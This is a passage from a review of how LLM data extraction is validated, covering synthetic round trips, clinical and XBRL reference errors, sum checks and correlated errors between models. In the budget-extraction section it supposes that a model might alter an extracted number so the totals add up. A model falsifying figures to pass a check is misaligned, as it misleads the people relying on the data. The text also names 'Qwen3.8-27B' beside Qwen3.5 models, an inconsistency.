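| All matched examples | 2.08% | 11.48% | 8.46% |

The human check was important because a round trip can succeed even when the text is wrong. Suppose a writer adds an hour to every night in Mara's sleep diary, and the reader learns to subtract one. The reader recovers the original record perfectly, although every sentence is false. Training on human-written text makes such a crude private code unlikely. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the first model's output is correct, so its mistakes can cause errors in the second, especially early in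 training.

Errors can also cancel without any joint training. The heart-disease narrative wrongly called type 4 chest pain typical angina, but if the recorded value is 4 and the extractor copies the number, the values match despite the writer's mistake. When a writer leaves out a fact, an extractor that guesses the most common answer will also sometimes fill it in correctly.

Even knowing how often the writer was wrong may therefore not reveal how often the extractor was. Suppose the extracted values differ from the record in 10% of fields, and a careful check shows that the writer got 8% of fields wrong. The extractor's error rate in reading the text could be anywhere between these limits:

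```
lowest:  10% − 8% = 2%
highest: 10% + 8% = 18%
```

At the lower limit, the extractor read all the writer's errors correctly, so they caused most of the mismatches. At the upper limit, it accidentally reversed all of them and misread another 10% of fields. The upper limit is very unlikely, but the example shows why we can't simply subtract the writer's errors from the total. If a template reproduces every field correctly, the two limits are the same.

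Doc2DB-Bench keeps a document only if an agent finds every planned fact in the text and can rebuild the database from it. If either check fails, the document is rewritten. This should remove many writing errors, but it could also remove passages that were correct but hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro to read.

Liang and colleagues describe this check as a rigorous comparison of the rebuilt database with the original. But all their agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only 70.8% when they tested it as an extractor on the finished documents. Either the check was easier than the test, perhaps because the writer had marked where each fact appeared, or it was less strict than it sounds. The seven PhD candidates who verified the documents are therefore an important safeguard.

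### Whether synthetic text is easier to read

A generated document that matches its record perfectly may still be easier to read than a real one. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for a prototype that handles insurance claims in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*. They started with Synthea, a program that generates medical histories for imaginary patients, and had a language model turn these into clinical notes. The model then wrote phone transcripts, adjuster notes and settlement documents for each claim, all from one shared summary to keep the names, dates and medical details consistent.

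The prototype extracted 14 variables, such as the severity of an injury and the risk of a lawsuit. Two pharmacists rated its results for 20 claims on ten measures, giving averages of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5. Their scores differed by at least two points in 38 of 200 cases. The pharmacists judged the results using the written documents, and the pipeline didn't keep the original structured data in its output. The ratings therefore show how reasonable the extractions seemed to experts, not how often they matched the record.

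Lieberthal and colleagues warn that text from language models "tends to follow predictable patterns that LLMs recognize well". They expect real claims to be less consistent and to contain more abbreviations, ambiguous passages and scanning errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test the prototype on real claims, so they can't estimate how much worse it would do on them.

The case notes offer some support for the idea that synthetic text differs from real text. Given one real and one synthetic note, a simple classifier could tell which was which about 97% of the time, and about 82% of the time using only surface features such as punctuation and sentence length. About 9% of the real notes were email threads, but none of the synthetic ones were. However, text can be recognisably synthetic without being easy to read, and the scores on Doc2DB-Bench show that models can write documents that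 are difficult for other models.

ExtractBench can isolate the effect of poor scan quality because it includes 38 documents in two versions, a clean original and a simulated poor scan, with the same correct values. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on the simulated scans and 93.6% on the whole benchmark. Comparing the scans with only their 38 originals would be fairer, but it still wouldn't measure the effect of differences in wording.

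Lieberthal and colleagues say that synthetic documents for insurance claims may not reproduce features such as badly scanned pages, handwritten notes in margins and dense specialist abbreviations. They recommend that insurers test the system on their own claims before using it.

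## Real records that exist as both text and structured data

Hospitals and companies often keep the same facts as both text and structured data without generating either one from the other. For example, a doctor writes up an appointment, and weeks later a research nurse fills in a database entry from the note, the lab results or a phone call. Comparing what a model extracts from the note with the database entry tests the model on prose that nobody wrote for a benchmark.

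But a mismatch now has more possible causes. The model may have misread the note, or the nurse may have typed the wrong value or left the field blank. The note and the database may also both be right but record slightly different things, such as the biopsy date in the note and the diagnosis date in the database.

### A cancer database and the notes behind it

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 100 patients who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer in Tübingen, Germany. Nurses and physicians had already entered the patients' details in MOMENTUM, an international research database. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, read the hospital's German-language notes and tried to fill in the same 61 fields for each patient. The fields included tumour stage, blood-test results and the ECOG score, which rates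 how well a patient manages daily life. The prompt contained five solved examples and a default answer for anything the note didn't mention. The model read each note five times, and the pipeline kept the majority answer.

The researchers developed their prompts on the first 90 patients (287 notes) and tested them on the last ten (36 notes). They used the database largely as it stood, with spot checks, as reference data for the development patients, but a medical physicist checked every entry for the test patients and corrected the wrong ones.

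| Database | Model | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific value | Same value | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| Specific value | Different value | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Specific value | "Unknown" | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| "Unknown" | Specific value | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Blank | Specific value | 4.7% | 2.5% |

The overall match rates, 83.6% in development and 83.8% in testing, include cells where both methods gave the same value and cells where both gave "unknown". Where both gave a specific value, they agreed about 90% of the time in each set. Some of those matches were easy because every patient had the same hospital and the same type of tumour.

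The model supplied a value in 45% of cases (6.8 out of 15.2) where the development database had no specific value. An audit against a direct readout would count all of these as false fills. Nachbar and colleagues checked one field, the date of the first ECOG score, which staff had left blank for 24 patients. The notes contained the date for 23 of them, so the error was usually in the database.

The model didn't do especially well on these patients either. Nachbar and colleagues write that it found all 23 dates, but in their table only 14 of its answers match the date in the note. In eight cases it gave a different date. In another it returned 1 January 1901, the pipeline's code for an unknown date, so the table counts one null as a specific value. For the remaining patient, the model made a false fill by supplying a date that wasn't in the note.

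The physicist had corrected the test patients' entries, so an extra value from the model is much more likely to be a mistake for these patients. The researchers attribute most of these to confusion between tumour stage based on examination and tumour stage based on tissue removed in surgery.

The physicist's review also found that about 7.5% of the values in the test patients' routine data needed changing, most often the dates of diagnosis and of the first ECOG score. Staff had therefore matched the corrected reference about 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the model. This comparison may slightly overstate the staff's accuracy, because a reviewer is more likely to accept an existing entry than to arrive at the same value independently.

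The model matched only five of the ten test patients' diagnosis dates, and some of the mismatches seem to come from gaps in the specification. Nine of the ten reference dates fall on the first of a month, which suggests that many notes gave only a month or a year and that staff filled in the rest by convention. In one case, the reference was 1 August 2009 and the model answered 1 January 2009. In another, the reference was 1 December 2019 and the model returned "12-19-2019", which isn't a valid date in the researchers' day-month-year format.

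A larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model matched less often (82.2% in development and 80.0% in testing) and filled in more of the blank fields. In the development set, some of those additions could be values that staff had missed, which the match rate would count as mismatches.

### How errors in the reference change the score

Suppose a model answers 400 cells and gets 360 right, or 90%. The reference is wrong in 30 cells, or 7.5%. The measured agreement depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the reference:

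| Reference | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 360 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 30 errors, independent of the model's | 333 | 0 | 83.3% |
| 30 errors, all shared by the model | 360 | 30 | 97.5% |

If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, the model is wrong in about three of the reference's 30 bad cells. The table's figures hold only if the model's wrong answers in those cells differ from the reference's. On yes-or-no questions, the two wrong answers would always match, which would raise agreement to 84.0%. A perfect model would score only 92.5% against this reference.

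Shared errors make the model look more accurate than it is, and they can lower the score of an improved version. If a new version corrected ten of the 30 shared mistakes, its true accuracy would rise from 90.0% to 92.5%, but its agreement with the reference would fall from 97.5% to 95.0%.

If 7.5% of the entries in the Tübingen development set were also wrong, and those errors were independent of the model's, the model's true accuracy there would be about 0.836 / 0.925, or 90%. Yet the same model scored only 83.8% against the corrected test data. Tuning the prompts on the development patients may have raised its accuracy on them, and ten test patients are too few for a precise comparison. The errors may also not have been independent, because notes sometimes give several conflicting dates, and a nurse and a model could easily pick the same wrong one. Without the independence assumption, a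 16.4% mismatch rate and a 7.5% reference error rate are compatible with any true accuracy from 76% to 91%.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, describes each reading as the correct answer plus an error that all readers share and an error specific to that reader. For amounts, subtracting one reading from another removes everything except the specific errors:

```
reading A − reading B = specific error A − specific error B
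```

Gun had four models search selected passages from 15,600 company reports for numerical limits that lenders had placed on the borrower's finances. Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. The full readings found a limit in 16 of the 220 sampled reports where all four models had found none, or about 5% after weighting the sample. All 16 omissions came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received. Similarly, a database and an extractor can both miss a lab result if they rely on the same summary letter and it leaves the result out.

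Several people reading the same text can produce a better reference than routine data entry. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, had three lung specialists answer ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients' notes, first separately and then by consensus. The specialists' separate answers matched the consensus 96.2% of the time, and seven of the 12 models did about as well. The specialists worked from the same prompts as the models, which included rules such as counting certain prescriptions as evidence of lung disease. Sharing these rules prevents many disagreements over definitions, but a bad rule would affect both the reference and the models' answers. The ClinicalTrials.gov study also relied on people reading the models' input, which avoids the problem of a database that drew on sources the models didn't see.

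### Company reports with tagged numbers

US companies file their annual accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, in a form that both people and programs can read. The machine-readable part uses XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, gives an example from Apple's report for fiscal 2021, where the page shows the number "880". The XBRL tags this number as `ProceedsFromIssuanceOfCommonStock` and records that it is in millions of dollars and covers the year ending 26 September 2020.

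In the current format, the tag surrounds the printed number in the report, so the data and the page usually contain the same digits. But the tag reflects a separate human judgement about what the number means, which can be wrong. Palantir, for instance, once attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines of a financial statement.

The text and the data can also differ when neither contains an error. Apple's 2021 report gives "other" financing activities for 2020 as −126. The following year's report gives 754 for the same line and year, because Apple had moved the 880 from issuing stock into "other" (880 − 126 = 754). An extractor reading the newer report and a program reading the older report's data would return different values, so a fair comparison has to use the same filing for both.

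An industry body, the Data Quality Committee, publishes automatic rules for finding tagging errors. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 4,545 error messages from these rules for 372 companies between 2020 and 2024. The largest group, 12.5%, concerned relationships between concepts, and 8.1% concerned negative values. The messages show that tagging errors are varied, but not how common they are, because the collection doesn't count correct tags.

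*FinAuditing* also tested 13 models on finding errors of this kind. Simple rules had already found every error in the test. The best score for reporting a value and calculating what it should have been was 13.9%, and the best model at finding wrongly applied concepts succeeded in fewer than 13% of cases. However, these models are old, the test limited answers to 512 tokens, and the model with the best arithmetic score failed mostly because its output had the wrong format. The results are therefore poor evidence of what current models could do.

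### Finding a number and naming it

An extractor that finds "880" on the page still has to identify what the number measures. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested these two steps separately in *FINTAGGING*, using the XBRL tags from 142 annual reports as the reference. DeepSeek-V3 was best at finding the numbers, with an F1 of 0.69. It found 84% of the tagged numbers, but 41% of what it returned didn't match the reference. Some of those could be real amounts that the companies hadn't tagged.

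Naming the right accounting concept was much harder. The models had to choose among 17,688 official concepts, and the best accuracy was 18.9%. A search program first narrowed the list to 200 candidates, but the right concept was among them only about 33% of the time, so even a perfect model would have failed in the other cases.

A better search might not have helped much. In another test that supplied the correct candidates, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose only to 21.4%. If the tests were otherwise the same, it correctly named fewer than 4% of the numbers that the search had originally missed. That seems very low, even if those numbers were unusually difficult, so the two tests may have differed in some other way.

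The reference itself wasn't perfect either. Two analysts reviewed a sample chosen to cover rare concepts, agreeing with each other 96% of the time with a kappa of 0.81. The paper treats this as evidence that the automatic annotations were accurate, but it measures only whether the analysts agreed. If each verdict was simply "correct" or "incorrect" and both analysts were equally strict, these figures imply that each of them rejected roughly 12% of the annotations:

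```
chance agreement = (0.96 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.79
0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79
```

Models did much better in a more recent comparison. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, used 2025 annual reports from 90 companies in English, French and Greek, and removed the tags before showing the text to the models. Eight general-purpose models chose the right concept for a marked number 97.3% to 99.4% of the time when given four options, and 89.4% to 97.5% of the time when given 20 options chosen to be harder to tell apart. Choosing from 20 options is far easier than choosing from 17,688, so these results don't show that models can now tag a report unaided.

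The models were weaker at finding every number for a known concept. They received a concept, such as revenue, and had to select all its values from about 40 numbered facts. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, selected exactly the right set 71.8% of the time. Among groups whose concept they had recognised, models missed at least one value 26.6% to 41.9% of the time. A typical error would be to select this year's revenue but miss last year's.

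Qwen3.8-27B is at the top of that range. It gave no valid answer on 34% of these items, mostly because it reached its output limit, so its omissions probably reflect that limit more than how well it reads. But Qwen3.5-122B had almost no invalid answers and still missed something in more than a quarter of the groups.

Errors in the tags had little effect on these scores. Two experts reviewed a tenth of the items and corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% in another. On those items, the corrections changed the eight models' scores by at most 1.4 percentage points.

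### What the structured data leaves out

European rules require individual tags mainly in the primary financial statements. In the notes, one tag can cover a whole block of text, including the amounts inside it. Qian and colleagues therefore left 2,244 untagged amounts out of the scoring. Treating a missing tag as a null would have penalized models for identifying real financial figures.

Commercial databases have gaps too. Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026) examined how companies break down their results by business segment in *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures*. Compustat, a database that accounting researchers often use, has no segment record for the pipeline company Kinder Morgan in 2017, although the company's report contains the information. For Adobe, Compustat typically omits product lines such as Creative Cloud, which the company reports within its Digital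 Media segment. The XBRL tagging format can represent product-line breakdowns by adding a product to the number's labels, so the gap comes from the database.

Because of these omissions, Liu and colleagues used an OpenAI model to extract the data from the reports. They then checked 100 extracted cells by hand in each of three rounds. For main segments, 97%, 91% and 94% were correct. For breakdowns within segments, the figures were 86%, 77% and 88%. Comparing the results with the database couldn't have shown this difference, because the database has little to compare with the breakdowns. The hand check couldn't measure how many values the model had missed, because it sampled only those the model had extracted.

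In *FinReporting* (2026), a deterministic program reads each filing and a language model verifies the result. The system sends a field to a human reviewer if the two disagree or the evidence is insufficient. The conflict rate, which is the share of fields sent to review, is useful for planning the reviewers' work, but it misses any mistakes that the program and the model share.

### Checking whether the numbers add up

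With financial documents, a program can also check the extraction without a second version of the data. If a model extracts the parts of a budget and the printed total, the program can test whether the parts add up to the total.

Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, applied this to the 2020–21 budget of Karnataka, a state in India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read 1,054 pages as images, one at a time, with the data from the previous page as context. The researchers had no correct version to compare with, so they relied on two kinds of check:

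| Check | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the detailed items add up to the printed total? | 1,634 | 1,304 | 79.8% |
| Does a total match the same total elsewhere in the document? | 677 | 648 | 95.7% |
| All checks | 2,311 | 1,952 | 84.5% |

The 84.5% isn't the share of numbers the model read correctly. Each total has four columns for different years and types of budget, and an error in any column seems to fail the check. If a typical total had five parts, the check would cover 24 numbers, and an error rate of slightly under 1% per number would make about a fifth of the checks fail. The paper doesn't report the average number of parts, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

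A failed check also doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. Martin tested 104,408 totals in 2,826 annual reports by reading the XBRL directly, and only 87.7% added up exactly as the companies had declared. Most of the failures were totals with a missing part. Among totals whose parts all had numbers, 98.7% added up. The SEC's filing system accepts reports whose totals don't add up.

*FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in financial statements. It first discards companies whose original data breaks rules such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. This makes the benchmark cleaner but removes the kind of inconsistency that an extractor will encounter in real filings.

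Checking sums is a good way to catch a misread digit, a dropped row or a subtotal that the model has counted as an ordinary item. It doesn't catch two amounts swapped under the same heading, because the total stays the same. It also misses correct amounts with the wrong labels, or a whole table in the wrong unit. If the model puts every figure for one year in another year's column, each column still adds up. If it leaves out a section along with its total, there may be nothing left to check.

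A model could also change a number to make the sum work. Aggarwal and colleagues explained the budget's structure to Gemini, so it had enough information to do this, though they report no sign that it did. Checking the sum would not catch such a change, but comparing the extracted numbers with the page would.

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the headings that the model extracted from different parts of the budget. The heading structures were identical in 74% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the volume. Comparing headings can reveal a missing or misplaced one even when the amounts add up. For each failed sum, their program lists the page, the row and the affected columns, so a reviewer can check whether the model misread the budget or the printed total was wrong.

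## Why two readings can agree and both be wrong

When the model and the program agree, we can conclude that the model read the text correctly only if we assume that the program's rules give the right answer, that the text contains the information in the record, that the model took its answer from the text instead of guessing, and that a misreading would have changed the answer. People usually defend all four assumptions with a single argument, that two such different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake.

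### How much a match is worth

The argument is a good one if the two readers' errors are independent. Let *a* be the chance that the model is right, *b* the chance that the program is right, and *K* the number of allowed answers, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other options:

```
match, both right = a × b
match, both wrong = (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (K − 1)
```

The question about Mara's sleep had three answers. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on questions like this and the program 95%:

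```
match, both right: 0.90 × 0.95     = 0.8550
match, both wrong: 0.10 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.0025
wrong share of matches: 0.0025 / 0.8575 ≈ 0.3%
```

The wrong share depends on the number of answers and the quality of the readers. In the last column below, the readers are as good as before, except that a common cause gives both the same wrong answer in 5% of cells.

| Allowed answers | Wrong matches, 90% and 95% readers | Wrong matches, two 60% readers | Wrong matches, 90% and 95% readers with a common cause |
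|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 31% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 18% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006% | 0.04% | 5.8% |

With a thousand possible answers, even two poor readers almost never agree on a wrong one. A common cause of error removes most of that protection. It also raises the agreement rate slightly, from 85.8% to 86.5% with three possible answers, while the share of matches that are wrong grows about twentyfold.

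If the program's and the model's errors were independent, a high agreement rate would support a stronger conclusion. When the program is right, the model matches it with probability *a*. When the program is wrong, the model matches it with probability (1 − *a*)/2 if there are three answers. The overall agreement rate can't exceed the larger of these probabilities, so if the two agree more than half the time, the model must be right at least as often as they agree. GPT-5.4's 91% agreement outside the nulls would then mean at least 91% accuracy. This conclusion depends on whether the errors are in fact independent.

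### Experiments on independence

Software engineers tested this assumption decades ago, because some safety-critical systems relied on a vote among several separately written programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

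Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, but some of them had made equivalent logical mistakes.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen even without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input, then for two versions:

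```
P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

The errors are independent overall only if every input is equally hard. Suppose a fifth of the inputs have a 21% failure rate and the rest have a 1% failure rate. The average is 5%, so if the errors were independent overall, both versions would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.89%.

Language models share much more than a specification, since they learn from overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

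*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) includes a small comparison of models with people. Software had replaced some quotations with text from the original document, and two outside readers judged whether each of 100 replacements kept the meaning, changed it, or was unclear. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol judged the same 100. The models chose the same label as each other 86 times, and the people did so 83 times. The models therefore did slightly better on agreement alone, but in six of those 86, both people had agreed on a different label.

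If the models had erred independently and equally often, their 14 disagreements would imply that each was wrong about 7% of the time. They would then have shared a wrong label about 0.3 times in 100, compared with the six observed. People can share mistakes too, so some of the six may be human errors.

Running the same model again is an even weaker check. Gun took 60 extracted records that Claude had accepted in two earlier readings and had Claude and GPT-6.2 Sol read them afresh. Claude accepted 57 and GPT-6.2 Sol only 42. Gun points out that choosing records Claude had already accepted favours Claude, but the same selection occurs when somebody treats a model's repeated answers as confirmation.

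A hand-written program is a much better check on a language model's extraction than another language model is, because it has no training data and doesn't interpret sentences. The errors it can share with the model come mostly from the instructions and data that people gave to both.

### The same rules and the same file

In the personal-memory audit, the extraction prompt included the allowed answers, rules for edge cases, a map of which sources bear on which questions, and a hint for each question. Yang and colleagues don't print those hints, but they summarise the ones they wrote for a different prompt that asks models to answer the questions outright. Under one of the summarised hints, an average of seven or more hours' sleep in a person's profile counts as evidence that they slept at least seven hours on most nights.

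Using the average to estimate how many nights reach seven hours is risky. If somebody averages 7.1 hours a night with a standard deviation of one hour, about 54% of nights reach seven hours. That is 16 nights out of 30, so the right bin is "10 to 19". A model given this shortcut as a hint and a program that implements it could both return "20 or more", and the audit would count their wrong answers as a match.

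Something similar may have happened with Taylor Ellis's payment log. Both readings inferred a high share of home cooking because the log lists few food deliveries. The corresponding hint in the answering prompt recommends this inference. If the extraction hint does too, the match shows that the model can follow the rule but doesn't show that the rule makes sense.

Writing the program twice doesn't catch errors in the rules that both versions follow. The two independent versions of the ground-truth code agreed on all 34,560 labels, but they used the same rules. One rule labels how often a person worked more than 8.5 hours on days when they planned to exercise but didn't. If the person missed exercise on two or fewer planned days, the rule returns "between 30 and 60%". For someone with exactly one missed day, the share can only be 0% or 100%, so both programs always return a false label.

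It's a reasonable fallback when there is little data, and Yang and colleagues correctly describe the comparison as an internal check of their formal definition. They report no such check of the direct readout. Such a check would catch coding errors, but not a bad rule in the specification.

The model and the program also depend on the same source files. A field dropped by a template tends to cause a mismatch, but if the file itself is wrong, as Mara's diary was, both readings contain the same error and match. In Yang and colleagues' data, even the best single source for each question, read directly by the program, gives the true final answer only 79.0% of the time.

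### Bins and guesses

The model and the program can also match when only the model has misread the data. The question about nights with seven hours of sleep has the bins "fewer than 10", "10 to 19" and "20 or more". Suppose people's true counts were spread evenly from 0 to 30, and the model wrongly added one night to every count. Only the counts of 9 and 19 would move to another bin, so the model would still match the program in 29 of 31 cases (93.5%).

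A model can do nearly as well without reading anything when one answer is usually correct. Yang and colleagues report the correct answers for 40 of the test people whose words and behaviour differ. When the question is what a person's late nights had in common, "No single factor" is correct for 37 of the 40, so always choosing it would score 92.5%.

When GPT-5.4 answered the question directly from the prose, with notes on how each source tends to be biased, it did not default to the most common answer. It gave social activity as the cause for 87.5% of these people and was right about only 17.5%. This task differed from extraction, but the result makes blind guessing a less likely explanation for the model's high agreement elsewhere.

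### Tests that separate the causes

An agreement rate can't distinguish a correct reading from a shared rule, a hidden miscount or a lucky guess. Changing the inputs or the readers can, although each test detects only some of the problems:

| Test | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change one field and write the text again | Guessing; miscounts near a cut-off | A bad rule that both readings follow |
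| Reword the text, leaving the facts alone | Reliance on one phrasing | A bad rule; guessing |
| Remove the evidence and expect null | Guessing; borrowing from another source | Miscounts |
| Write the program without seeing the prompt | Rules that the question doesn't imply | Errors in the source file |
| Check matches by hand | Most problems, if the checker starts from the text | Rare errors |
| Require a supporting passage | Invented values | A real value in the wrong field |

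For the first test, raising Tuesday's sleep in Mara's diary from 6.8 to 7.2 hours should change the answer from "two" to "three", while raising Monday's from 7.5 to 8.5 should not change it. Edits near the cut-offs reveal a miscount of one. A model that guesses will miss edits that should change the answer, and a model that reacts to any edit will change its answer when it should stay the same.

This would be easy to do with the personal-memory data, because its text comes from templates. Yang and colleagues regenerated the data under nine combinations of source bias and missing records. But they scored the resolvers only on readout atoms, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would have read the altered text.

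Gun used controlled edits to test the two models that served as judges in the disclosure study. The models read short passages in which an economic event had affected a company, and altered versions in which the effect was only possible or the event was hypothetical. Both models accepted all 20 passages with a real effect and rejected all 40 altered versions. They also rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted a defect.

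Despite those perfect scores, the same two models disagreed on 14% of the study's 700 real records. Clear-cut edits are a good test of whether a model responds to the text, but they don't predict well how it will handle borderline cases, where most of the shared mistakes probably are.

For the removal test, one could delete every bedtime from Mara's wristband log but leave the diary unchanged. The model should then return null for the wristband. If it still gives an answer, that answer may be a guess or come from the diary. The latter could happen in the personal-memory audit because the model received all five sources in one prompt.

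Gun did the reverse, adding passages from other reports to 18 sections of company reports in which four models had found no current or past economic shock. Seventeen of the passages met the definition of a shock, while one broke off before describing any effect on the company. Claude and GPT-6.2 Sol each found all 17 and ignored the incomplete one. In 22 sections that Gun had left unchanged, Claude again found nothing, but GPT-6.2 Sol flagged six. Five of those described standing conditions or proposed rules, which the definition excludes. Some of the added passages didn't fit the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to spot.

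A programmer who sees the question but not the prompt will make different choices about defaults, missing days and boundaries. Agreement will probably fall, but the new mismatches will show which answers depended on a rule that somebody had added. The higher match rate had hidden that rule, and one can now decide whether it is sensible.

One can also keep the records fixed and change only the definition. Claude had rejected 448 of Gun's records under a strict definition of a valid record. When it reread those records with only the original extraction prompt, which was looser in several places, it still rejected 381. The stricter wording therefore explains only about 15% of the rejections.

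### Checking the matches

Researchers who check only the disagreements, where at least one answer must be wrong, will miss any error that both readings share. Finding shared errors requires checking a random sample of the matches, which must be large if the errors are rare. If a sample of *n* matches contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 error-free matches. The personal-memory audit has about 40,200 matches, so a 1% error rate would mean about 400 wrong cells.

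Gun had Claude, as a blind reader, check 40 of the sections in which all four models had found no shock, and Claude found none either. The upper limit on the share of such sections with a missed shock was still 9%. In Gun's earlier study of loan conditions, a similar check did find omissions, all traceable to rules that the models shared.

The checker should read the source and the question before the extraction rules. A checker who reads the rules first is likely to approve any answer that follows them, even if it is false.

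### When the passage is real but the answer is wrong

Requiring the model to quote its evidence guards against invention and shows a human checker where to look, but it doesn't establish that the answer is right. In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on extracting named fields from images of documents. For the 1,661 receipts, forms, invoices and contracts in one part of the benchmark, they also counted each extracted value as faithful if it appeared anywhere in the document's machine-read text.

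Models that scored higher on extraction generally had more faithful values too, but models with similar faithfulness rates could have very different F1 scores. The paper's examples of errors show why. One model gave an address that appears nowhere in the document, which the check would catch. Another put the net total in the field for the gross amount, and another copied a line near the address instead of the address itself. Both values are on the page, so they pass. A model that misread a tax of 2.32 as 4.32 would fail, unless 4.32 appeared elsewhere in the document.

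None of the models is newer than 2025, so their scores are of limited interest now. But a newer model can still copy a value that appears on the page into the wrong field.

Gun's disclosure study shows how often a record can have a good quotation but a wrong answer. The extraction prompt asked for a word-for-word quotation with every record. In one group of 150 records, Claude judged that the quotation supported the event in 96.4% of cases, weighted to match the group's make-up. It judged that the event had the right label in only 61.2% and that the record met every part of the strict definition in 28.2%. Gun hasn't validated these verdicts against human coders, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

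Counting questions have a further difficulty, because no sentence in Mara's diary contains the answer "two". The model would have to list the nights it counted. The list would be worth asking for anyway, since a program could check it night by night and catch miscounts that the bins hide.

A strict quotation check can also reject good answers. When a model read the risk section of a report by Skyworks Solutions, a chip company, 4 of the model's 32 quotations about risk factors failed the check because they ran across bullet points. Gun's original pipeline then rejected the entire response, including a separate economic-shock record that had passed all its checks.

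### How the rules changed a financial variable

Gun's study is mainly about that kind of rule. Four language models had extracted economic shocks from 15,600 annual reports that US companies filed between 2000 and 2025. Gun kept the stored responses fixed and changed only the rules for turning them into data, so none of the differences in the data came from the models reading the reports differently.

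Rejecting a whole response whenever one part failed left 77.6% of the available risk sections usable for all four models. Judging each part separately raised this to 98.6%. The original rule had also skewed the sample, since it kept only 61% of the pre-2010 sections of more than trivial length. Treating the missing responses as "no shock" could make shocks seem more common over time only because fewer responses failed.

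The choice of sections and labels mattered even more. A researcher could read only the risk section, or add the sections on the business and on management's view of the company's results. The researcher could also count only named events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, or include a category for other economic events. With responses from Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, the share of reports with a current or past shock ranged from 33.7% under the narrowest rules to 89.4% under the broadest.

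If someone had written a direct readout for this task using the same rules as the model, the two could have agreed perfectly at either 33.7% or 89.4%. Their agreement would have given no reason to prefer either variable.

The choice can even reverse a finding. Gun compared the shocks with a separate indicator of whether a company had trouble meeting the terms of its loans. With all three sections included, Gemma's responses divide the reports into three groups:

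| Shock in the report | Reports | With loan trouble |
|---|---|---|
| At least one named event | 4,011 | 13.7% |
| Only the leftover category | 3,905 | 17.6% |
| None | 948 | 10.3% |

Counting only named events puts the middle group among the companies without a shock. Loan trouble is then less common with a shock than without one. Counting the leftover category moves that group to the other side and reverses the difference:

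```
named events only:         13.7% − 16.2% = −2.5 points
leftover category counted: 15.6% − 10.3% = +5.3 points
```

These differences are calculated directly from the group totals. Gun's regressions, which also account for the length of the risk section, the year and the industry, give −2.1 and +5.3. The signs reversed for all four models when Gun went from the narrowest rules to the broadest, but the change was statistically detectable for only two. For Gemma 4 26B, the change was no longer detectable after Gun excluded nearly empty risk sections, adjusted for the length of all three sections and removed leftover records that mentioned financial difficulties.

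### Why checking precision isn't enough

Checking whether the extracted records are correct may not settle the matter. Gun checked the records that the looser acceptance rule had recovered. By Claude's strict verdicts, they were valid 3.8 percentage points less often than the records accepted originally, with a 95% interval from 16.4 points worse to 9.1 points better. The check detected no loss in validity, but it can't rule out a fairly large one.

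Even a narrower interval would have covered only what the models returned, and precision can be high when recall is low. To estimate recall roughly, Gun took 70 named events that Claude had accepted and counted how often each model reported an event that another model had supplied. The rates ranged from 48% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super to 87% for Gemma 4 31B. This calculation leaves out events that all four models missed.

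Precision also doesn't determine the bias in a regression, because the bias depends on which reports contain the errors. If wrong records were scattered at random, they would usually pull a difference like the one above towards zero. But some of Gemma's leftover records described the company's own losses or bankruptcy instead of an economy-wide event. Claude and GPT-6.2 Sol each rejected 17 of 68 leftover records because they didn't concern the wider economy or a whole sector, but rejected at most 2 of 54 named records for that reason. Companies with such leftover records are more likely to have trouble with their loans, so the errors can create the association that the regression is supposed to measure.

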